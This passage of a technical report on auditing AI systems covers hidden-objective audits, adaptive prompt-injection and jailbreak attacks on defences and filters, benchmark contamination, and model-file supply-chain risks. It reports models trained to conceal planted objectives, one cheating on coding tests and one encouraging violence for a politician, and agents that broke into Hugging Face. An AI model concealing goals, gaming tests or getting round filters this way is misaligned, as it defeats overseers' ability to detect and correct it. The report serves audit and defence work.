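With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

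- Text completion reached 58.0%. The model continues a piece of raw text that is not laid out as a conversation.
- User-turn generation reached 53.2%. The model writes the next message from the user instead of the assistant's reply.
- Prefilling reached 51.6%.

These methods may work because training against confessions mostly affects what the model writes as the assistant. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When asked to write user messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

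The three methods outperformed chat only when they were automated, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts and returning all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, they did no better.

White-box tools helped less, and only on some models. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models where the researchers had planted the behaviour through documents describing it and used the weaker of two kinds of training against confessions. They made almost no difference where the researchers had planted the behaviour through example conversations. With the stronger training against confessions, they did slightly worse than chat. On the hardest group of models, no tool, black-box or white-box, beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

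Part of the problem was that the agent made poor use of evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes a similar weakness. Audit reports cited about ten pieces of evidence when the auditor had white-box material and about four when it did not, but they cited almost as many as ten when the researchers had made the material irrelevant by shuffling it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tested extra black-box material by giving an automated auditor transcripts of the model's earlier behaviour. It found no convincing benefit, although it tried only one kind of transcript, in coding tasks.

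The *AuditBench* agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger model might make better use of internal evidence. *AuditBench* also notes that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training.

### Training data may matter more than weights

The two studies' seemingly conflicting results on white-box access are not directly comparable, because the successful teams in the auditing game had training data and the *AuditBench* agent never did. No team in the game had the weights without the data, so the game does not show how much the weights alone would have helped.

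Access to the training data probably determined the outcome of the game. Team 3 succeeded using the weights only for things an API would also have allowed. Marks and colleagues later used a small separate model to search the training data for text similar in meaning to the sentence Team 1 had used. One of the made-up documents ranked 20th out of 4.5 million samples, so an auditor could have found it this way without using the audited model.

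The weights were still useful when the auditor had only an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate. In these cases, searching the data for similar text usually failed, but the model's internal features could lead the auditor to the documents.

There is also some evidence about what auditors can find with a model's weights but without its training data. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game's model on Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to conceal its objective. Text completion and user-turn generation then revealed almost nothing, though these methods had exposed the biases in 11.4% and 1.2% of samples in the original study. But a feature from a sparse autoencoder that was made for ordinary Llama, and had never processed the made-up documents, still responded when the model exploited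 a bias. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical topics, and the researchers did not test whether an auditor would have understood it.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes in a narrower behaviour, encouraging extreme acts, including violence, that would benefit one politician. The models did this in about 70% of conversations in which the user held suitable extreme views, and almost never otherwise. Five black-box techniques, including prefilling and user-turn generation, detected nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then the best result was 17%. Lamerton and Roger wrote only ten prompts for each technique, so a larger automated search might do better. However, a separate automated auditor failed to distinguish these models reliably from ordinary ones.

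Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These are small numbers, but a single clear example would be enough to start an investigation. Screening could still miss poison that looks harmless, such as the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, so their results support giving auditors access to data but do not show that access to weights is less useful.

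### What commercial APIs allow

The insurer can use all three of *AuditBench*'s best methods on its claims model, because it runs the weights on its own machines and controls exactly what text goes in. It may not be able to use them all on its hosted model. The methods count as black-box because they need only inputs and outputs, but many commercial APIs restrict the form of the input.

Anthropic's newest models no longer allow prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers in mid-2025, but prefilled requests to Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 now return an error, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

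Raw text completion has been disappearing for longer. In 2023 OpenAI labelled its text-completion API "legacy" and said it did not plan to release new models for it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for the last three models that used the API. User-turn generation normally needs raw text completion too, because the tester has to end the prompt with a marker that opens the user's turn. A tester with a chat API can ask the model to imitate a user, but the answer still comes from the assistant, the part of the model that has learned to conceal things.

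Anthropic has also restricted a related technique, in which a tester rewrites earlier parts of a conversation to see how the model would continue. On its newest models, the API rejects such edits unless the tester agrees to remove the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this is meant to prevent distillation, the practice of training another model on Claude's reasoning without permission. The company acknowledges legitimate reasons to edit a conversation, but the restriction can also block an auditor's edits.

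A customer testing a hosted model is therefore often closer to the 35.5% that the agent achieved with chat than to the 58.0% it achieved with text completion, and the provider's terms of service may limit testing further. The exact percentages apply only to *AuditBench*'s models.

### The right access depends on the question

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* examines when an audit needs more than black-box access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this on three tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the audited model each auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was. "Data" in their title means these queries and transcripts, not the audited model's training data.

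In the first task, the auditor estimated how much a model's average prediction differed between two groups of people. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, at least for the larger auditors, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference depends only on the model's outputs. If the insurer wants to know whether its hosted model treats two groups of customers differently, more test cases would probably help more than more access.

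Access mattered most when the developer might be cheating. In this task, some of the answers the auditor received were the model's answers to a different input. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions could do no better than guess, however many queries it had. It did better when it could also see the raw score behind each prediction, and better still with access to some of the model's internal layers.

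The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored each auditor by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal activity. With activity from the internal layer closest to the output, they averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with all 3,000. Adding deeper layers helped very little for most of the models. A provider that refuses to release its weights could therefore give auditors much of the benefit by sharing a single layer's activity.

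However, these auditors had learned from labelled examples of lies. On kinds of lie not in those examples, their average score fell to 0.67 even with full access, and for one kind, more access made the results worse. The first two tasks used very small models with five input values, so they are better evidence of which kind of access helps than of how much it would help on a commercial system.

### The access that outside evaluators get

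A company that deploys someone else's model typically has its own logs, prompts and records of the model's actions, but no weights or training data, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). A regulator or outside investigator may have only inputs and outputs unless the model's owner cooperates. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that competition is making developers more secretive about their data and model designs.

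Auditors can see far more than an ordinary customer when the developer cooperates. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that three researchers from METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and its partner Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

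The investigation covered seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved, so they could not rerun the situation to see what would change its behaviour.

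Access that depends on a developer's goodwill can also affect what evaluators write. The investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and METR says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and praises OpenAI for being forthcoming. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but twice invited the team back to answer the team's questions and fill gaps in the data.

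The Decoder reports that METR has since set out what a thorough investigation would need. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data automatically, for example to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. Ideally, they could have parts of that data removed and the model retrained, to test whether those parts caused the behaviour.

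## Why robustness scores mislead when training data and defences are hidden

A robustness score is harder to interpret than an auditor's discovery of a hidden objective, which is valid however much access the auditor needed. The score depends on how hard the tester tried to make the system fail and on whether the model had already seen the test, and a customer who receives only the score doesn't know either of these things.

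### The worst case and its upper bound

Take one of the insurer's invoices, $x$, whose correct reading is $y$. Let $A(x)$ be the set of altered versions that the claims assistant should cope with, such as every scan of that invoice up to a certain level of blur. Let $c(f(x'), y)$ equal 1 if the model $f$ reads the version $x'$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Worst-case robustness is then

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x' \in A(x)} c(f(x'), y)\right].$$

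The minimum is 1 if the model reads every allowed version of an invoice correctly, and 0 otherwise. The expected value averages this over the invoices the insurer receives, so $R$ is the share of invoices that the model reads correctly in every allowed version.

If the list of alterations is short, the insurer can find the minimum by trying them all. Five date formats and four page rotations, for example, make only 20 versions of an invoice. Blur, wording and layout allow far too many versions to try, so testers use an attack, a procedure that searches $A(x)$ for a version on which the model fails. If the attack finds one, the minimum for that invoice is 0, but the minimum may also be 0 when the attack fails, because a better attack might have found such a version. Apart from sampling error, the measured score is therefore an upper bound on $R$.

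Suppose one attack succeeds on 60 of 1,000 invoices and another succeeds on 80, including 30 of the same invoices. The robustness score is 94% against the first attack and 92% against the second. If an invoice counts as robust only when it survives both, the score is 89%, and testing further attacks can lower that score but not raise it.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warned in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that developers may end up optimising a model against the usual attacks instead of the true worst case. They used attacks that need no gradients to cut the accuracy of several then-recent defences to near zero, which shows that white-box attacks are not always the strongest. But a tester with the weights can run every black-box attack as well and, given enough time, will get a bound on worst-case accuracy at least as tight as one found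 without them. The insurer's hosted model could therefore score higher than its downloaded one only because the insurer has fewer ways to attack it.

Even the exact value of $R$ would not be enough, because it is an average over invoices. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a score of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. A dishonest claimant can choose which kind of invoice to submit, so the insurer also needs the score for each kind.

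### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Many published scores come from a fixed list of attacks written before the defence existed. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence and keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out. Researchers working on image classifiers learned the difference when others broke their defences. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) noted that other researchers had quickly shown most papers proposing defences to be incorrect.

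The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a model, and others to stop prompt injection, in which third-party text contains instructions to the model, like the hidden line in an invoice telling the assistant to approve the claim. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. One defence, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones.

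For one defence, the researchers also measured how much knowing the design helps an attacker. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge. A tester who did not know about the defence would therefore have reported 24% robustness, where an informed tester found 5%. Anyone who tests a hosted model without knowing what defences surround it is in the uninformed tester's position, although the 19-point gap is only an illustration because it comes from a single defence on a single model.

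The team also tested four filters, separate programs that inspect text and block whatever looks dangerous. Its automated attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. In these tests, the attacking program received each filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback, neither of which a customer of a hosted model would normally see.

These results assume a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. The benchmarks differed from one defence to another, so the figures can't be used to rank the defences. They are also only upper bounds on robustness. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers in a competition with more than 500 participants collectively succeeded every time.

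Later studies found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the highest attack success rate for each of several defences on a small model, which averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was 11.5 points. The attacks generated by the *AutoDojo* (2026) benchmark got past most of the defences that had stopped fixed attacks. In a few cases they did worse than fixed attacks, mostly against defences that were already weak, so a tester should run both kinds and count every failure.

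The gaps range from about 11 points to more than 90, so the insurer cannot correct a vendor's fixed-test score by subtracting a standard amount. It has to ask how the vendor tested. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that defences working outside the model, for example by controlling which tools an AI agent may use, are usually tested on a fixed benchmark.

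The insurer should also ask what the vendor trained the defence on. Nasr and colleagues note that such filters typically learn from known attacks. If the fixed test contains the same attacks or close variants, the filter may only be recognising its training examples.

### Which part of the system refused

When a hosted model refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from a filter or from the model itself. Whoever runs the filter can easily tell which, because a blocked request produces a stock message and never reaches the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put one text filter in front of two open-weight models, sent 100 harmful requests in each setting, and counted the two kinds of refusal separately.

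| What the filter could read | Filter's blocks | Filter's share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Only a harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | 99% |

A normal results table would describe all three settings the same way. The third cannot occur in real use, because no filter receives a plain copy of what an attacker has disguised, but researchers have published results from it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues traced the practice to shared testing code that had no way to record the difference.

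The image setting matters more to the insurer, whose customers upload photographs. In another comparison, the system with an image-reading filter refused 100 of 100 harmful requests and the system with a text-only filter refused 91. All 91 of those refusals came from the model itself. An insurer that saw only the totals might credit the text-only filter, and then lose the protection by switching to a different model behind the same filter.

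### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the insurer tries $n$ altered invoices and the assistant handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence limit is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

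The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. So 100 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and 3,000 clean tests with a rate of up to 0.1%. After 3,000 clean tests, an insurer that handles 200,000 claims a year could still see 200 failures a year. To lower the limit to one in a million, it would need 3 million clean tests.

Tests can easily fail to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are ten slight variations on each of 300 invoices, and variations of the same invoice tend to pass or fail together, the insurer has closer to 300 independent tests, and the limit is closer to 1%.

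The bound also holds only for inputs like those tested. In *AutoDojo*'s fixed tests, PIGuard stopped every attack on every model. The rule would give a low failure rate, which may well be correct for attacks of that kind, but Nasr and colleagues got past the same filter 71% of the time with attacks of a different kind. Attackers don't pick inputs at random from the insurer's test set, and someone who knows a planted trigger can use it even though random testing would almost never hit it.

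### A 5.6-point drop with two explanations

Train-test overlap can make a robust model look brittle. Suppose a model can truly answer 70% of the questions in a public test. It met 20% of the questions during training and now answers those correctly 98% of the time. Its score is

$$0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 98\% = 75.6\%.$$

The insurer then rewords every question. If the rewording defeats the memorised answers without making the questions any harder, the score returns to 70%.

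The insurer can't tell from the two scores whether its model memorised answers or is brittle. A model that had never seen the test could produce the same scores. Its 75.6% on the original questions would reflect real ability, and it would lose 5.6 points because new wording confuses it. In that case, the insurer should worry about invoices with unfamiliar layouts. The model that memorised answers copes well with new wording but is less capable than its first score suggested.

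An evaluator who knew which test questions overlapped with the training data could tell the model with memorised answers from the brittle one. On the 80% of questions that were new to it, the model with memorised answers scores 70% both before and after the rewording. The brittle model would normally lose points on those questions too. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), which covers AI models that read pathology slides, calls on developers to provide what this comparison requires: a list of training datasets, the measured overlap with the test, and separate scores for clean and contaminated items.

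Drops of this kind are common in current models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' scores on 89 coding tasks with their scores on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets the drops as a sign that the models had overfitted to familiar tasks, but brittleness could also explain the scores.

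There is some separate evidence of memorisation by Kimi. On a different coding benchmark, it stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. When prompted to list its instructions for a task that asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, Kimi included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task mentions none. This example isn't conclusive, because a model that knows choral music might guess the usual ranges. The counts may also contain errors, since an automatic judge made them.

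The evidence about base models, which have had only the first and largest stage of training, is much stronger. After answering one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in order, with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a typo from the original, "examble", which reasoning ability does not explain. Across many prompts, the model reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, including the answers.

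*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* then marked every recited item wrong and recalculated the averages over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, dropping it from first to last of four models, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. The correction is deliberately harsh, because a model could have solved some of the recited items anyway. In the example above, it would give 56% instead of the true 70%. If the search found all the leaks, ERNIE's real ability lies between its two averages, a range of about 17 points, which is too wide for choosing a model.

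### Few developers report the overlap

The developer has the training data and can directly measure how much it overlaps with the test questions. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, checked 30 models and found enough public information to assess the overlap for 9. Developers had released the training data for four of these, and for the other five they had published overlap figures or described how they removed test questions before training.

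More recent counts are lower. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed the overlap. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined 41 entries for open models, each covering one release or a group of variants, and found that none met the same criterion. That criterion is stricter than the one behind the earlier count of 9 in 30, so the drop to zero does not prove that disclosure declined. Some of the 41 entries received no credit because overlap had been measured for only a few benchmarks, and the criterion covers all the relevant ones. Fourteen of the 41 also described the data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and, in principle, measure the overlap themselves.

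Even with access to the training data, developers can measure its overlap with a test only imperfectly. They usually search for runs of words that appear in both. This misses translations and paraphrases, and it can flag stock phrases such as "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list". Developers also choose different run lengths and thresholds, so one company's 5% overlap may not be comparable with another's.

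### Testing for contamination from outside

Without the data, a tester has to infer from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a test.

| Method | Access needed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model the start of a test question and see whether it supplies the rest | Outputs | The developer may have trained the model not to recite; the opening may make the rest easy to guess |
| Let the model keep writing after its answer and look for other test questions | Outputs, with control over when the model stops | Finds only what the model recites word for word |
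| Check how improbable the model finds the rarest words in a question | Probabilities for the question's own words | Predictable text looks familiar even when it is new |
| Compare the probability of the questions in their published order with shuffled orders | Probabilities for long passages | Misses questions that the model saw singly or in another order |
| Compare scores on old questions with scores on new or reworded ones | Outputs | The new questions may be harder; brittleness looks the same |

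The shuffling method has the clearest statistical basis. If a model has never seen the test and the order of the questions is arbitrary, it should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. The published order would then have a 1% chance of ranking first when compared with 99 random orders. If it does rank first, that is good evidence that the model saw the questions in that order, but it doesn't show how many points this added to the score.

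Zhang, Klyman and colleagues recount a famous early comparison of GPT-4's results on old and new questions. OpenAI had reported a strong score for GPT-4 on programming contest problems and claimed there was no contamination. Someone then found that GPT-4 solved 10 out of 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

Several of these methods are prone to false alarms. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) found a substantial number on medical questions and treats a positive result as circumstantial evidence. The sentences in WinoGrande, a test of common sense, come in near-identical pairs, so a model can reproduce one by copying the other. This may explain why all four models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* seemed to have leaked between 12% and 15% of the test.

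Hosted models are the hardest to check, because few of the methods in the table work without raw text completion or word probabilities, and many commercial APIs provide neither. Even where the methods work, a negative result means little, because training on a question can improve a model's answer without making the model able to reproduce the question.

The insurer can avoid much of the problem by testing on its own past claims, which were never on the public web, as long as it keeps those claims out of fine-tuning. If it sends them to the hosted model, it should also check the provider's terms, because stored test queries are one way that test questions get into later training data, according to Zhang, Klyman and colleagues.

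### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was once the standard measure of how well AI models write software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of 500 problems from an older benchmark, each checked by three experts. For each problem, a model gets a real bug report from an open-source Python project and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests check whether the fix works.

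In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct fixes. For one problem, the tests required a function name that does not appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

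Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for honest improvement.

A model that has memorised the original fix can pass despite such flaws, because the fix already meets the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter from the project's release notes that the tests required but the bug report did not specify. The 31 problems account for 6.2 points on this benchmark, although OpenAI does not show that memorisation explains all of the solutions.

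OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. For at least some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or details of the task word for word. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed them.

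This was a black-box test, at least for the two competitors' models, and it was enough to discredit the benchmark. OpenAI could show that each model had seen some of the problems, but not what it would have scored if it hadn't. A buyer who compared models on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 still can't tell how much of the difference in scores was due to skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

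OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Models questioned in the same way about its tasks showed fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and none reproduced a complete fix. But some of these tasks are public too, so later models may show more memorisation.

### Certificates from queries alone

Attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while a certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no allowed alteration can change the answer. Many certification methods trace a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer. This requires the weights, so the insurer can't use these methods on its hosted model. They also become slow or uninformative on large models.

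Randomised smoothing needs only queries. The tester runs the model on many noisy copies of an input, as in the defence against backdoors described earlier, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the collection of noisy copies, so it can barely alter the vote. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the winning answer has a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is more than one half. Then no change smaller than

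$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.25$, if 1,000 noisy copies of a photograph all get the same answer, $p$ is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence by the 3/n rule, and $r$ is about 0.69. If 100,000 copies all agree, $r$ is about 1.00, so a hundred times as many queries extend the guarantee by less than half.

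A radius of 0.69 would also be too small to cover someone editing a digit in the invoice total. In a colour picture 224 pixels square, changing every value by half of one brightness level out of 255 would exceed it.

Certifying 3,000 pictures with 1,000 copies each takes 3 million requests. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the model alone, so the earlier proof about certifying finished models does not rule the method out. The insurer would therefore also have to add noise and take votes in live use, and pay for the extra queries. More noise gives a larger certified radius but makes the answers less accurate. Versions for text delete or replace words at random, but they too need a fixed set of possible answers. They might cover a decision to approve a claim or refer it to a person, but not a drafted letter.

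If a vendor supplies a certificate, the insurer can test it by attacking the system within the stated radius. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* notes that one valid counterexample within that radius contradicts the guarantee. For a hosted model, the certificate covers the combination of model and filters that answered the queries, and it no longer applies once the provider changes either.

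## Undocumented libraries and model files

A test score or certificate applies to one combination of parts, so the insurer needs a list of those parts. It also needs the list to find out which published flaws affect it.

### Matching flaws to software

When someone reports a flaw, a vulnerability database gives it an identifier and records the package and versions it affects. For example, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) covers LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program call many providers' models in the same way. The record lists the ecosystem (PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages), the package name (litellm), and the first and last affected versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8). A scanner reports every entry in the insurer's inventory with the same ecosystem and name and a version in that range, so an entry for LiteLLM 1.82.6 produces no alert.

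AI systems have several kinds of part that inventories tend to leave out, so the scanner never checks them.

- Developers usually list only the packages they chose themselves. In the 48-project stack described earlier, transitive packages outnumbered direct dependencies by more than two to one.
- A developer may copy a function, or a whole library, from another project. Any flaw in the code comes with it, but the original package name and version number may not.
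- A container image bundles an application with everything it needs to run, such as operating system packages, Python packages and sometimes model files. Each installer keeps its own records and files copied in by hand have none, so often no single manifest covers the whole image.
- A program typically loads a model by passing its name, as a piece of text, to a download function. A dependency scanner ignores ordinary text, so the model never enters the inventory.

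Matching also fails if the flaw has no record. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions among developers on GitHub and the model hub Hugging Face. The number of discussions was growing far faster than the number of formal vulnerability reports. The total is approximate because they tested the classifier on only 100 posts, but a keyword search would have missed most of these discussions. Records are also scattered across sources. Wang and colleagues had 597 candidate flaws after removing duplicates, and 57 of these came from four security companies' reports rather than from the two official databases or the bug bounty site they searched.

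### Known flaws in 52 language model projects

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) examined the code of 52 open-source language models. The code imported 482 different Python packages, which had 890 recorded vulnerabilities. About 48% were of medium severity, 30% high, 18% low and 4.5% critical. Three packages (TensorFlow, Django and Ansible) accounted for 632 of the 890, so the total mostly reflects a few large, closely studied projects.

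Many of the projects provided little dependency information for a scanner to check. Only 30 of the 52 had a file listing their dependencies (33 by another count in the same paper). These files listed about 12 packages on average, while the average project imported 39, some of which come with Python and don't need to be listed.

Of the 33 projects, 25 allowed at least one package version with a known flaw. Requiring an exact version did not prevent this, since 19.8% of such requirements pointed to a flawed version. The figure for looser requirements was 28.5%, but it probably overstates the risk because the researchers counted any range that included a flawed version, while an installer normally picks the newest version in the range.

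| Stage | Median delay |
|---|---|
| From the first flawed release to public disclosure | 56.2 months |
| From disclosure to a fix, for the 28% of flaws fixed after disclosure | 25 days |
| From the fixed release to the model project's update | 11 days |

The 11-day figure understates the delay because it covers only updates that happened. Only 9 of the 52 projects had merged any security-related change that the researchers could confirm, and the slowest update took 502 days. The delay before disclosure is by far the largest, and a better inventory would not shorten it. Half of these flaws were in released packages for more than four and a half years before a scanner could have matched them to a known vulnerability. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median delay of 39 months.

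Liu and colleagues did not check whether the projects ever call the flawed code. Some tools do check this, which can spare an organisation a lot of unnecessary patching.

### Why loading a model can run code

Loading a model file in some formats can run code as well as read data. Python's pickle format, which many PyTorch model files use, stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Some of these instructions call a named function, because complicated objects often need one to construct them. By default, the loader does not restrict which function is called, so whoever made the file can choose one that runs commands on the user's machine. These commands run during loading, before the model processes any input.

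SafeTensors, a newer format, has no such instructions. The file starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loader only has to read them into memory.

PyTorch can also load older files in a restricted mode that accepts only certain types of object. But the safety of loading a file also depends on the library. Liu and colleagues cite CVE-2025-32434, a critical flaw in PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 that let a malicious weights file run code through a loading method that developers had thought safe.

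A safer file format does not remove every danger. A model's page on a hub can include Python code, which some loading functions will run if the developer sets `trust_remote_code`. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores the model's operations along with its weights, and an attacker can hide harmful operations among them. A SafeTensors file can also contain a backdoored model.

### Where flagged models end up

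Hugging Face shows warnings from outside security scanners beside model files. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) investigated who uses flagged models anyway. They searched GitHub for the exact names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. They also used Hugging Face's data to find applications on its site that use these models, and other models fine-tuned from them.

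| Where the models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 | 419 derivatives, with 22,963 downloads |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 applications, and other people had fine-tuned it into 24 more models. Only four of these had moved to SafeTensors, and scanners had not examined most of the 24. Someone who downloaded a derivative might therefore see no warning, even though the original was flagged.

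The researchers then studied how developers load flagged models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and excluding test code. They converted each file into a graph of its data and control flow, and searched for recurring patterns around the model's name. In the simplest pattern, the code passes the name directly to a loading function. In others, the code first stores the name in a variable, passes it through one of the developer's own functions, or loads the model only if a condition is met.

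None of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin, a comparison of its hash or any attempt to make the file safe. The conditions served other purposes, such as checking whether a copy was already on disk. This method finds only common structures, so it could miss a few developers who verify their models, but it shows that verification is not normal practice.

The researchers also looked for places where code loaded a flagged model using a method relevant to that model's flaw. They found 554, and in 553 of them a safeguard was missing, switched off or unavailable. In 272 cases, the developer had used a loading function with no safeguard against unsafe files. In another 261, the function had a safeguard, but the developer had not enabled it or had turned it off.

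These counts probably overstate the immediate danger. PyTorch has used its restricted mode by default since version 2.6, so code that omits the setting is riskier with older versions. A scanner's flag also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and the flagged model with the most references is a tiny one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. Finding a model's name in a program doesn't prove that anyone ran the model. But the search missed names that programs read from configuration files or assemble while running, so the true number of uses could be higher.

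For ordinary packages, tools such as Dependabot compare a project's dependencies with new advisories and alert the developer. Nguyen and colleagues found no comparable mechanism to warn a developer whose code loads a flagged model. The insurer can partly make up for this by listing its models, each with a name, fixed revision and hash, and checking the list against the hub's warnings.

### Parts that have to match

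Some parts work properly only with particular other parts, and often no file records which. A wrong combination can still load and run.

An adapter is one example. It stores a small change to a base model's weights. In the most common type, the system replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

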